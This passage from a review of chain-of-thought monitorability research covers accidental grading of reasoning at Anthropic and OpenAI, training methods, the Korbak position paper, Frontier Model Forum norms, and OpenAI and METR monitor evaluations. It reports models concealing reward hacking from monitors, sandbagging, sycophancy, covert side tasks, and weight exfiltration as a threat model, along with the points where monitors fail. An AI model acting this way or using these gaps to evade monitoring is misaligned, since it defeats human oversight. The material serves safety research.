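Keeping the reasoning away from graders has proved difficult in practice. Redwood Research describes three incidents at Anthropic. The largest exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. The incident with Opus 4 seems to have resulted from confusion inside Anthropic about whether it wanted to avoid such training.

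Redwood argues that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 will miss the fault only about once in 4,000 tries. The same audit would have at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. For faults that rare, Redwood suggests an automated test that alters only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes.

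Redwood thinks these incidents matter mostly as evidence of careless processes. It notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on monitorability, and guesses that spillover from training on outputs has affected Claude's reasoning more than the accidents have. In the same post, Redwood praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training.

OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It built a system to detect chain-of-thought grading, applied it to past training runs and found that graders had seen the reasoning in some of them. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's conclusion that this was unlikely to have done much harm. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories.

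OpenAI's main evidence was that access to the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the measure unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded chains of thought and looked for changes in their properties. All but one of those experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model.

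Redwood said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It still worried about changes too rare for these measurements to detect. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalised it only in those, training might remove the mentions without changing the rest of the reasoning. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

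Redwood adds that OpenAI's training runs may be so large that even a tiny fraction of one exceeds the training in most published experiments. The argument is reasonable, but the review overstates the fraction by giving 1.5% of 0.1% as 150 trajectories in a million instead of 15. Outsiders cannot check the argument because the amount of computing involved is commercially sensitive.

Even in Redwood's bad scenario, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. But developers would learn less about the model's general tendencies, and future models trained on its outputs could inherit the problem.

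*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. These checks might catch a decline in readability, whatever its cause, but to answer Redwood's concern they would need to cover rare statements as well as average behaviour.

### The case for grading the steps

Some researchers think developers should in certain cases use process supervision, which is training that grades the reasoning steps themselves. An outcome-based grader rewards a correct answer even when the argument for it is wrong or the model cheated to get it. A grader that checks each step could withhold the reward in both cases. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this possibility, and allows that future research may favour process supervision even if it makes chains of thought harder to monitor.

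Process supervision might also help keep the reasoning readable. DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language was a simple version of this. A developer could also penalise a model for using words in strange senses, or reward it for considering the rules it is supposed to follow.

Process supervision looks safest for mathematics and similar work, where the grader can check a step without trusting the model. In the worked example of the greatest common divisor, the line "1071 = 2 × 462 + 147" is correct regardless of who wrote it or why, so a model rewarded for correct arithmetic has to produce correct arithmetic. Process supervision looks riskiest for statements about intentions, which are often what a safety monitor most needs to read. A model can earn a reward for writing "I will repair the function properly" and then rewrite the test anyway.

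A grader meant to check only the arithmetic may also react to other things in the text. A developer who wanted the benefits of process supervision would have to test for this, perhaps with Redwood's method of altering the reasoning and seeing whether the reward changes.

### Training reasoning to be informative

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October 2026, mainly proposes training the chain of thought for monitorability without using a monitor. MacDermott and colleagues had earlier rewarded models for a monitor's accuracy, with only limited and inconsistent gains. Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning that carries information about the output.

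The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output. The procedure then calculates how probable each output would be after every one of those chains of thought:

reward = [log P(output after its own reasoning) − log(average P(output) over all the chains of thought)] / length of the output in tokens

Suppose there are four chains of thought, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, and the natural logarithm of 0.8 minus that of 0.275 is about 1.07 before dividing by length. If the output were equally probable after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would add no information about the output beyond what the prompt already implied. Raising this reward increases the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty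 about the output.

The procedure caps the reward for the most informative quarter of responses, so that training concentrates on the rest. A second term penalises the model if the outputs that follow a given chain of thought move too far from what the original model would have produced. This is meant to stop the model from inventing a private code, which would make its reasoning informative only to itself.

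Anwar and colleagues applied this training to the coding model that had learned to evade its monitor, and to a model that had learned concealment from synthetic documents:

| | Coding, before | Coding, after | Customer support, before | Customer support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with misbehaviour | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of misbehaviour the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

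In the coding test, undetected misbehaviour fell from about 85% of attempts to 17%. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%, and the share of fully correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught more of the remaining hacks but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other attempts.

The results for shortened reasoning were more mixed. When applied to the most heavily compressed model, the training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on graduate-level science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on a broader set of exam questions and only 24% on competition maths. The paper's claim that the training recovers "most or all" of the loss overstates the last two results.

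The method also helped with a model that nobody had deliberately damaged, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers asked monitors to predict from part of the model's reasoning whether it would respond safely to a harmful request. On the HarmBench benchmark, one monitor's accuracy rose from 61% to 70% and another's from 64% to 75%, where guessing scores 50%. The gains on two other benchmarks were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

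This is consistent with Baker and colleagues' work, because the two kinds of training reward different things. An agent that cheats and says so loses its reward under the monitor's penalty but does well under the mutual-information reward, since its reasoning makes its action easier to predict. Anwar and colleagues started their coding experiment by reproducing the damage that Baker and colleagues had warned about. Their work does challenge a strict reading of the norm, on which any training aimed at the chain of thought is harmful.

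The improvement in the coding model was also partly a change in behaviour. When the researchers had the old model write code from the new model's reasoning, 47.6% of the programs were correct, almost the same as when the new model wrote them. Training had mostly taught the model to write reasoning that led to honest solutions. That is welcome, but it differs from training a model to disclose its cheating in its reasoning. Reasoning can predict code very well without revealing that the code is a cheat, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

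The researchers had deliberately damaged most of the models in these experiments, and they say the method still needs to be tested on naturally occurring failures in stronger agents. They also propose testing whether the gains survive further training and renewed pressure to evade a monitor. Until someone has done that, developers have more reason to use the method alongside the norm than to treat it as permission to start grading chains of thought.

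## The case for preserving readable reasoning, July 2025 to January 2026

Accepting some extra cheating in training to keep the reasoning honest makes sense only if readable reasoning is valuable enough to justify the cheating. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that it is, in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Four of them announced the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, on 15 July.

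The paper has 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and six at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The others came from Meta, Amazon, several safety organisations and a few universities. Four other people endorsed the paper: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

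According to a note on the first page, the authors were giving their own views and not necessarily those of their employers, so no company had promised anything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, wrote in the discussion under the announcement that the paper created "common knowledge" of the dangers but "doesn't commit anyone to anything".

### Why long reasoning has to be written down

Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer does one round of calculation and passes its results to the layer above. The network runs through the whole stack once for every token it produces. A layer can also use information from earlier tokens, but only what the layer below it computed for them. Information therefore moves only upward through the network, one layer at a time. To use a result from the top of the stack in a new calculation at the bottom, the model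 has to write it out as a token and read it back in.

Suppose a small network can do at most four dependent steps per token, where each step needs the result of the one before. Its task is to start with 3 and, 12 times in a row, square the current number and keep the remainder after dividing by 59.

| Pass | Starts from | Results that stay inside the network | Number written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9, 22, 12 | 26 |
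| 2 | 26 | 27, 21, 28 | 17 |
| 3 | 17 | 53, 36, 57 | 4 (the answer) |

If the network wrote a dot instead of 26, the second pass would have to start again from 3 and would get no further than the first. The network therefore needs to write two intermediate numbers. In general, a network that can do k steps per pass needs n/k passes, rounded up, to solve a problem with n dependent steps, and it needs to write an intermediate result after every pass except the last.

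A monitor reading this chain of thought would see 26, 17 and 4, but not the other nine results. The monitor could still check the work, since anyone who knows the rule can confirm that 26 leads to 17 in four steps. But a network that could do six steps per pass would write only one intermediate number, and one that could do 12 would write none.

The number of steps a person would take is a poor guide to whether a model has to write its steps down. Someone adding up 12 numbers would probably do 11 additions in a row. The same small network could add them in pairs, going from 12 numbers to six, then three, two and one. That takes four rounds, so it could give the total without writing anything down. The squaring problem is different because each step needs the result of the previous one, although with numbers this small a real network might memorise the answer.

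Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this argument mathematically in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only a narrow class of problems when it answers directly, but that with T written steps it can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve. They also trained small Transformers on four tasks. One of them, addition with remainders, can be done in parallel, and even a very shallow network can learn it. The other three, including repeated squaring, are thought to need one step after another. The networks needed only a few layers for these three tasks when they used a chain of thought, but needed a great many layers or failed altogether without one.

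How much computational power a chain of thought adds also depends on its length. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds much more. The review *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place Transformers without a chain of thought in a similarly limited class.

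These theorems describe what happens as problems get longer, so they don't show how much a particular model can do in one pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed a way to measure this. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper calculated upper limits ranging from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. A single step of reasoning may take a great many basic operations, so these figures are best used to compare designs.

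### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to reveal misbehaviour. The first is necessity, meaning the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. The second is propensity, meaning the model tends to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

The stronger reason is that some tasks require a model to write out its reasoning, whatever its habits or goals. This applies to harms that take long planning, such as copying its own weights to an outside computer without anyone noticing, or sabotaging a project over many steps. A model that stops writing out its reasoning will fail at such tasks. METR's experiments support this, since models that needed written reasoning to decode a difficult clue almost always showed the steps.

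Propensity covers all other cases, including simple misconduct that a model could commit in a single pass. It has been useful in practice. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flawed test, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" when misled by instructions planted on a web page. Researchers have also found models reasoning about goals they were hiding and noticing that they were being tested. It is unclear how many of these models needed to write these thoughts down.

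Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave after moving to OpenAI, added that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when instructed to. But this propensity to reveal information can change with the next round of training. When a task doesn't require written reasoning, an alarming chain of thought is good evidence of a problem, but an innocent-looking one is only weak evidence that the model is safe. The hint experiments mostly tested this propensity, so their mixed results are roughly what one would expect.

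### The externalised reasoning property

The position paper combines these ideas in what it calls the externalised reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, Transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought."

The first part follows from the architecture, but the second is an observation about how developers have trained models so far. The mathematics doesn't require the written text to make sense to people. The network in the squaring example could write "river" for 26 and "copper" for 17, and the words would work equally well as memory if later passes could decode them. Korbak and colleagues expect ordinary language because models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing and then tend to use words as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that scaling up reinforcement learning could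 weaken this tendency.

The property also guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears. An agent repairing a program might need to write pages about the code, then decide in a single forward pass to leave a security hole in it. Even if the pages were accurate and readable, they might contain no sign of the decision for a monitor to detect. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on hard tasks the chain of thought may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

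Legibility and coverage, the two scores in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, roughly correspond to these two gaps. Coverage is an imperfect match because a chain of thought can include everything needed to reach the answer and still omit a motive.

### Four threats

Korbak and colleagues name four developments that could make chains of thought less useful.

- **Drift away from readable language.** Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't reward readable text. By November 2025, Korbak said that models were already using some words in odd ways, though it was unclear how much this hindered monitors.
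- **Direct training of the reasoning.** Developers might reward reasoning for being short, polite or free of alarming content. The experiments by Baker and colleagues had already shown how this can teach a model to hide its cheating.
- **Indirect pressure.** Feedback spillover can change the reasoning even when training grades only the answers.
- **New architectures.** A model that carries intermediate results forward as numbers would not have to write them as words.

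*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* demonstrates this indirect pressure in practice, using a monitor that sees only outputs. It also offers two countermeasures that improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

In the LessWrong discussion, Brendan Long argued that the paper had understated this pressure. He noted that users can get Gemini to reason in emoji, and Claude to reason its way to a wrong answer. Neither behavior helps a model reach correct answers, so both suggest that ordinary helpfulness training also affects the reasoning. Rauno Arike replied with a counterexample. When told to write "think" 20 times and nothing else, DeepSeek-R1 was likely to keep reasoning for more than a minute, while a DeepSeek model without reasoning training complied. These are anecdotes, but together they suggest that reasoning training weakens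 a chat model's habits without removing them. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's senior authors, cared much more about the argument from necessity. He would have thought monitorability worth studying even if developers had trained the reasoning to look harmless.

New architectures threaten that argument directly, and Korbak called them probably the most worrying of the four threats. The effect on depth is easy to calculate. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard Transformer:

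depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of values the network holds for each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Each logarithm is rounded up. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, 8,192 values per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the number of values per token raises the depth only to 5,400, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 10,320. If the same model took 1,000 reasoning steps in internal numerical states, with no words in between, its depth would be about 5.2 million.

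Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and they expect ordinary scaling to raise the figure only slowly. The necessity argument will therefore probably hold for larger Transformers for some time, but a single design change could invalidate it. A major limitation of their measure is that it counts text as readable if it descends from ordinary language training, even if later training has made it gibberish. A model with a low depth therefore has to write, but people may not be able to follow what it writes.

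Some designs are harder to classify. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is about 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if the intermediate states are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. In other designs, the lower layers can use results that the upper layers computed for earlier tokens. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, points out that information could then return to the lower layers without passing through any text. Limiting the depth of each token would then no longer limit the depth of the whole response.

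### What the paper asks of developers

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

They suggest several kinds of test. One would use another model to judge whether the reasoning is clear. Another would measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which bears directly on whether it needs to. A third would edit the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did, and a fourth would measure how often monitors catch agents misbehaving in realistic tasks. They also want teams of people to try to defeat the monitors, because many harms might come from a person or model trying to avoid detection.

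The paper doesn't set a passing score for monitors because how good a monitor has to be depends on what happens after an alert. In the earlier example, 9,999 false alarms were far too many for human reviewers. If an alert only makes the agent try again, and each try uses few resources, a developer may be able to tolerate a high rate of false alarms.

Developers would publish the results, along with the methods and their limitations, in system cards, the reports they release alongside new models. In November 2025 Korbak said that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability. Davies and Bearman proposed four indicators: whether the reasoning reads naturally, whether it is faithful, how often monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much seeing the reasoning helps them. Their 2026 audit found that none of the three companies disclosed all four.

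Korbak and colleagues give three examples of how developers might apply the recommendation on training and release decisions. A developer considering an architecture without readable reasoning might decide whether to go ahead, and record the decision in the system card if it releases the model. A developer whose model becomes harder to monitor during training might return to an earlier version. If grading the reasoning steps made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor, a developer might reasonably accept the loss. Korbak and colleagues warn that an unconditional promise to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out safety methods that work better.

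They take no position on whether developers should show the raw reasoning to users. Showing it might let users notice and report problems the developers had missed, but it would also put developers under pressure to train the reasoning to look presentable.

### Whether severe harm needs long reasoning

A model's need to reason in text protects people only from harms that require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms do, but they call this an open question.

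Their case is strongest for an agent acting against the wishes of the people around it. To copy its weights to an outside server, the agent would have to find a route, get access, avoid leaving traces and adapt when something went wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add some theoretical support. If widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain general planning problems, so a model would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

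The case is much weaker when people have already given the agent the power to do harm. If a company lets a model approve changes to important software, the model can let a dangerous one through by writing "approved", which doesn't require a plan. Korbak and colleagues concede that not all dangerous actions will require reasoning, especially as people routinely trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. The protection that comes from models needing to reason before they can do harm may therefore shrink because of how people use the models, even if the models stay the same.

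As models improve at reasoning internally, fewer tasks also require them to write out their reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* concludes that a developer relying on this argument would have to establish which dangerous things a model can do without a chain of thought and show that none of them could cause a catastrophe. Developers would need to repeat that work for each new model, because a test showing that one model can't plan an attack without a chain of thought doesn't apply to its successor.

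Even success on that point might not be enough. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that monitoring can fail even when written reasoning is necessary.

The paper's supporters mostly defended its approach as a way to gain time. According to the announcement, the approach might not scale to superintelligence, even one that reasoned in English. The hope was to study capable models and practise safety methods while the reasoning was still readable. Jacob Hilton thought the advice sensible for the moment, but would not have been surprised if the externalised reasoning property disappeared within a few years. He also doubted that developers would keep to a firm rule against optimising the chain of thought once breaking it became substantially useful, and praised the paper for asking them to weigh the harm to safety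 instead. Developers can accept this flexible advice more easily than a firm rule, but they can also more easily set it aside when a more capable design comes along.

### What the Frontier Model Forum adopted

On 27 January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum turned much of this argument into recommended norms for the industry. Its brief cites the position paper and the proof by Li, Liu and colleagues for the claim that standard architectures can't reason at length without a chain of thought. It contains four norms:

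- develop and publish evaluations of monitorability
- all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice"
- all else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning
- treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures

The third norm goes further than the position paper, which asked developers only to consider whether to proceed with an unreadable design and to document their choice. The Forum prefers readable reasoning "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". These methods try to read a network's internal calculations directly, and the Forum judged that they could not yet replace written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had taken no side on whether companies should disclose raw chains of thought, but the Forum declined to recommend it.

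The brief matters because it comes from the industry's own body rather than from employees writing as individuals. But its norms are recommendations, and the Forum describes several of them as one consideration among many. "All else equal" is a large exception, since a developer would normally adopt a new architecture because it is cheaper or more capable. The Forum's example is an easy case, in which a developer turns down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The brief gives no guidance on changes that greatly increase capability but moderately reduce legibility, and doesn't explain how anyone would show that interpretability had caught up.

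## Measuring how well reasoning can be monitored, December 2025 to April 2026

When Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, very few existed. In December 2025 OpenAI published a large group of them in *Monitoring Monitorability*, with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, each a set of tasks and any tools the model has for doing them. OpenAI used the tests to study how monitorability changes when models reason for longer, go through more reinforcement learning or get bigger.

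### Three types of evaluation

To score a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer without relying on the monitor. OpenAI's evaluations determine it in three ways.

An intervention evaluation tests whether a monitor can tell why a model's behaviour changed. Like the hint experiments, it compares the model's behaviour with and without one change to the prompt. In one task, the change is a hint about the answer to a science question from GPQA. If the hint affects the model's answers, the monitor should find signs of its influence in the reasoning.

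A process evaluation uses problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that nobody can solve without certain theorems. Human experts list the solutions in advance. If the model gets the right answer, it must have used one of them, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took. If the model found a valid solution that the experts had missed, the monitor would look worse than it was.

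In an outcome-property evaluation, researchers look for a property they can check in the model's output. In one coding task, passing the tests requires something that should be impossible without cheating, such as a program that finishes in an unrealistically short time. If the program passes, the model has presumably cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of this in the model's reasoning or actions. But if the model passes honestly by writing a cleverer program than the designers thought possible, the evaluation counts this as cheating and lowers the monitor's score for correctly raising no alarm.

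Outcome-property evaluations come closest to what developers want from a monitor in practice. Much of the suite involves no serious misconduct. Its "neutral" evaluations test whether a monitor can follow the reasoning in ordinary tasks, and others cover sycophancy (changing an answer to please the user) and gender or racial bias.

### The g-mean² score

A monitor that flags every run catches all misbehaviour but is useless. OpenAI therefore uses a score that also takes account of false alarms. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, give the basic formula:

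g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-negative rate is the share of acceptable runs that the monitor does not flag, or one minus the false-positive rate. The formula squares the geometric mean of the two rates, which gives the metric its name.

| Monitor | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.891 |
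| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.891 |
| Flags half of all runs at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The monitor in the first row is the one from the earlier example of a million runs, where over 99% of its alerts were false. It still gets a high score because the score doesn't depend on how common bad runs are. The true-positive rate is calculated only from bad runs, and the true-negative rate only from acceptable ones.

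The monitor in the second row has the same score but would raise ten times as many false alarms. A monitor that caught 60% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged one acceptable run in 10,000 would score only 0.60. In the same million runs, it would raise about 160 alerts, 60 of them for bad runs, so a developer with few reviewers might well prefer it.

AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), an article from an American think tank, reports that 2.1% of GPT-5's responses were deceptive. OpenAI's monitor caught 84% of these, and 81% of its alerts were correct. If these figures all describe the same traffic, the monitor wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest responses and had a g-mean² of about 0.84. With the same error rates but only one deceptive response in 10,000, its g-mean² would have been the same, but only about 2% of its alerts would have been correct.

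### What OpenAI found

OpenAI ran the suite on its own models and on three others whose full reasoning it could read: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. It concluded that most frontier reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors given only actions and final outputs did far worse than those given the reasoning.

Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, but both findings can be true. OpenAI increased how much a model reasoned, while Chen and colleagues compared responses that did and didn't acknowledge a hint. More reasoning can make a model's chains of thought more informative on average, even if some of the longest ones leave things out.

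Monitoring failed most clearly on sycophancy. OpenAI used Scruples, a collection of everyday moral disputes, to test whether a monitor can tell when the model is changing its judgement to suit the user, and found very low monitorability. Agreeing with someone takes no planning, so the model has little need to write about it, as with the easy hints in METR's experiments. This is a substantial gap because sycophancy is common in ordinary use.

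OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. Such training could plausibly have made the models harder to monitor, through length limits, indirect pressure on the reasoning or random drift. OpenAI treats the runs as only two data points and doesn't rule out a decline in much larger ones.

Xiong and colleagues found that the effect depends on what a model trains on. They trained two small open-weight models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on various sets of problems using reinforcement learning for 800 steps. With maths alone, average g-mean² rose by 0.11 at its best point in the first 300 steps, then fell 0.04 below that peak. With a mixture of maths, code, science and instruction-following problems, the early gain was 0.15, followed by another 0.09. The early gains are probably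 slightly overstated because they use the best of several noisy measurements. Better task performance did not reliably improve monitorability, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be easier to monitor.

### Model size and the monitorability tax

A larger network does more calculation for each token it writes, so less of its reasoning might appear in the text. To test this, OpenAI pretrained a family of models to predict text, varying the compute by a factor of 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks.

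OpenAI ran each of these models at several levels of reasoning effort and compared their monitorability at equal capability, with capability measured by average scores on science, maths and programming tests. It controlled for capability since a small model might be hard to monitor simply because it reasons badly. A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match the capability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

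OpenAI calls what a developer gives up for easier monitoring the monitorability tax. As an invented example, suppose a large model solves 70% of a set of problems with little reasoning. A smaller model might also solve 70% by writing out much more reasoning, which is easier to monitor but takes more computing time. If the large model had used that extra time to reason for longer, it might have solved 73%. The tax is the extra computing time, or the three percentage points the large model could have gained with it.

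OpenAI thinks developers may need to accept this tax to deploy models safely in high-stakes settings. Accepting it is hard because competitors who choose the larger model get more capability for their money. The evidence for the size of the tax is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The capability tests closely resembled the training tasks, and the comparison didn't account for how long users would wait for an answer.

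### Better monitors and follow-up questions

Larger and more capable monitors generally did better on the same GPT-5 Thinking traces. Reasoning models also monitored better when they reasoned for longer. A developer can therefore learn more from an existing trace by using more compute for monitoring, though no monitor can recover information that the model never wrote.

OpenAI also tested asking the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", while keeping the original prompt, reasoning and answer in context. The model then wrote a new chain of thought and a new answer. Giving these to the monitor generally improved its accuracy, especially when the model had done little reasoning the first time, and repeating the question helped further.

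The improvement was smaller when the monitor could see only the follow-up answer and not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI tried only a few questions and calls the results preliminary. The method is attractive because a developer can use it only in suspicious cases, instead of having the model reason longer on every run.

OpenAI acknowledges several limits to the suite as a whole. Each evaluation tests one aspect of the reasoning, and many kinds of misbehaviour remain untested. The tasks may be unrealistic, and models may recognise them as tests. If models misbehave less often in tests, there will be fewer runs with misbehaviour to test a monitor on. The neutral evaluations would still work, but nobody knows how well their results predict whether a monitor would catch real misconduct.

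### METR's side tasks

OpenAI's evaluations mostly measure what a model reveals when it isn't trying to hide anything. In January 2026 METR published early results from a prototype called SHUSHCAST. METR gave each agent a main task, such as looking up an election result, and told it to complete a side task without alerting the monitor. There were six main tasks and nine side tasks.

METR told the monitor about only the main task. The monitor read a record of the run and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else. METR set the alert threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of runs in which the agent did only the main task.

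In runs where the agent completed the side task, monitors caught GPT-5 an average of 52% of the time when they could not see its reasoning and 80% when they could. At a 5% false-positive rate, this corresponds to g-mean² rising from about 0.49 to 0.76. The catch rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 72% to 78%. This gain may have been smaller because METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, but there was also less room for improvement because monitors already caught Claude more often without them. The two agents' figures come from different sets of runs, so they are not directly comparable.

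METR corrected the GPT-5 figures twice. It first reported catch rates of 39% and 92%, changed them to 30% and 88%, and revised them again to the current figures in July 2026. The gain from reading the reasoning fell from more than 50 percentage points to 28, which is still large. The test is also noisy. About six of the 120 innocent runs determine the threshold, and the widest confidence intervals spanned about 50 percentage points.

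More capable models were better both at monitoring and at avoiding detection. METR compared models by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. When monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, agents were more likely to succeed undetected if their time horizon was long relative to the monitor's. This is a reason for caution about having weak, trusted models supervise much stronger ones by watching only their actions.

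Monitors often noticed strange behaviour but decided it was harmless. The strongest monitors nearly always caught side tasks that involved a lot of visible activity. They struggled when the agent could do most of the work in its reasoning and then write down a short answer, since a monitor that saw only actions had almost no evidence to judge. But when monitors read everything, some records were too long to process. This happened with 23% of the records for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and METR counted each of these as a failure to notice anything.

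METR had not trained or carefully prompted the agents to conceal their reasoning, and most of them made little effort to hide what they were doing. Reading an agent's reasoning could therefore help much less if the agent were better at concealment.

### Separating real effects from chance

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets in its suite, along with code for calculating g-mean². In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that they left out evaluations that relied on private or restricted data. They also fixed a problem with how the original paper scored intervention evaluations.

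Because a model may give the hinted answer even without the hint, the researchers run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, and estimate the hint's effect by subtracting one rate from the other:

effect = rate of hinted answers with the hint − rate of hinted answers without it

The original paper kept every question where this estimate was above zero. But when a hint has no real effect, chance puts the estimate above zero about half the time. The monitor then loses points for failing to find an influence that doesn't exist.

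Guan and colleagues keep only questions where the hint's effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Some questions will still pass by luck, and calculating the score from the same runs used to select them would exaggerate the hint's effect. The researchers therefore split the runs randomly, using 18 of each 30 to decide whether to keep the question and the other 12 to calculate the score. They keep a question if the effect in the first group is more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance.

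Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 12 of 18 runs with the hint and 3 of 18 without it. The effect is 0.50 and the threshold is about 0.28, so the researchers keep the question. If the counts were 8 and 5, the effect would be 0.17 and the threshold about 0.31, so they would drop it.

Now suppose that, in the remaining 12 runs of each kind, the model gives the hinted answer 8 times with the hint and 2 times without it. The share of the 8 hinted answers that the researchers can attribute to the hint is at least

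(8/12 − 2/12) / (8/12) = 0.75

That is 6 of the 8, but nobody can tell which 6. A monitor that flags any 6 of the 8 therefore gets a true-positive rate of 100%. This can overstate the monitor's performance, since two of the 6 it flagged could be answers the model would have given anyway.

The new filter changed how Guan and colleagues interpreted one worrying result from the original paper. An evaluation of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, had appeared to show monitorability falling late in a large reinforcement-learning run. When they examined the responses, they found that many of the late wrong answers weren't the ones the prompt had hinted at. The model had apparently stopped sandbagging on those questions and was just making mistakes.

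From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions passed the new filter, too few for OpenAI to report a score. So there is no longer good evidence that monitorability fell, but there is also no measurement of whether the model would still have revealed sandbagging at that stage. Filtering also makes models harder to compare, because a hint that works on one may not work on another, so their scores can come from different questions.

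Other developers can now use the same method. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam matched another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on the process evaluations and on an evaluation based on GPQA. The same frontier model monitored both, so differences between monitors didn't affect the comparison.

### A lower score for GPT-5.4 Thinking

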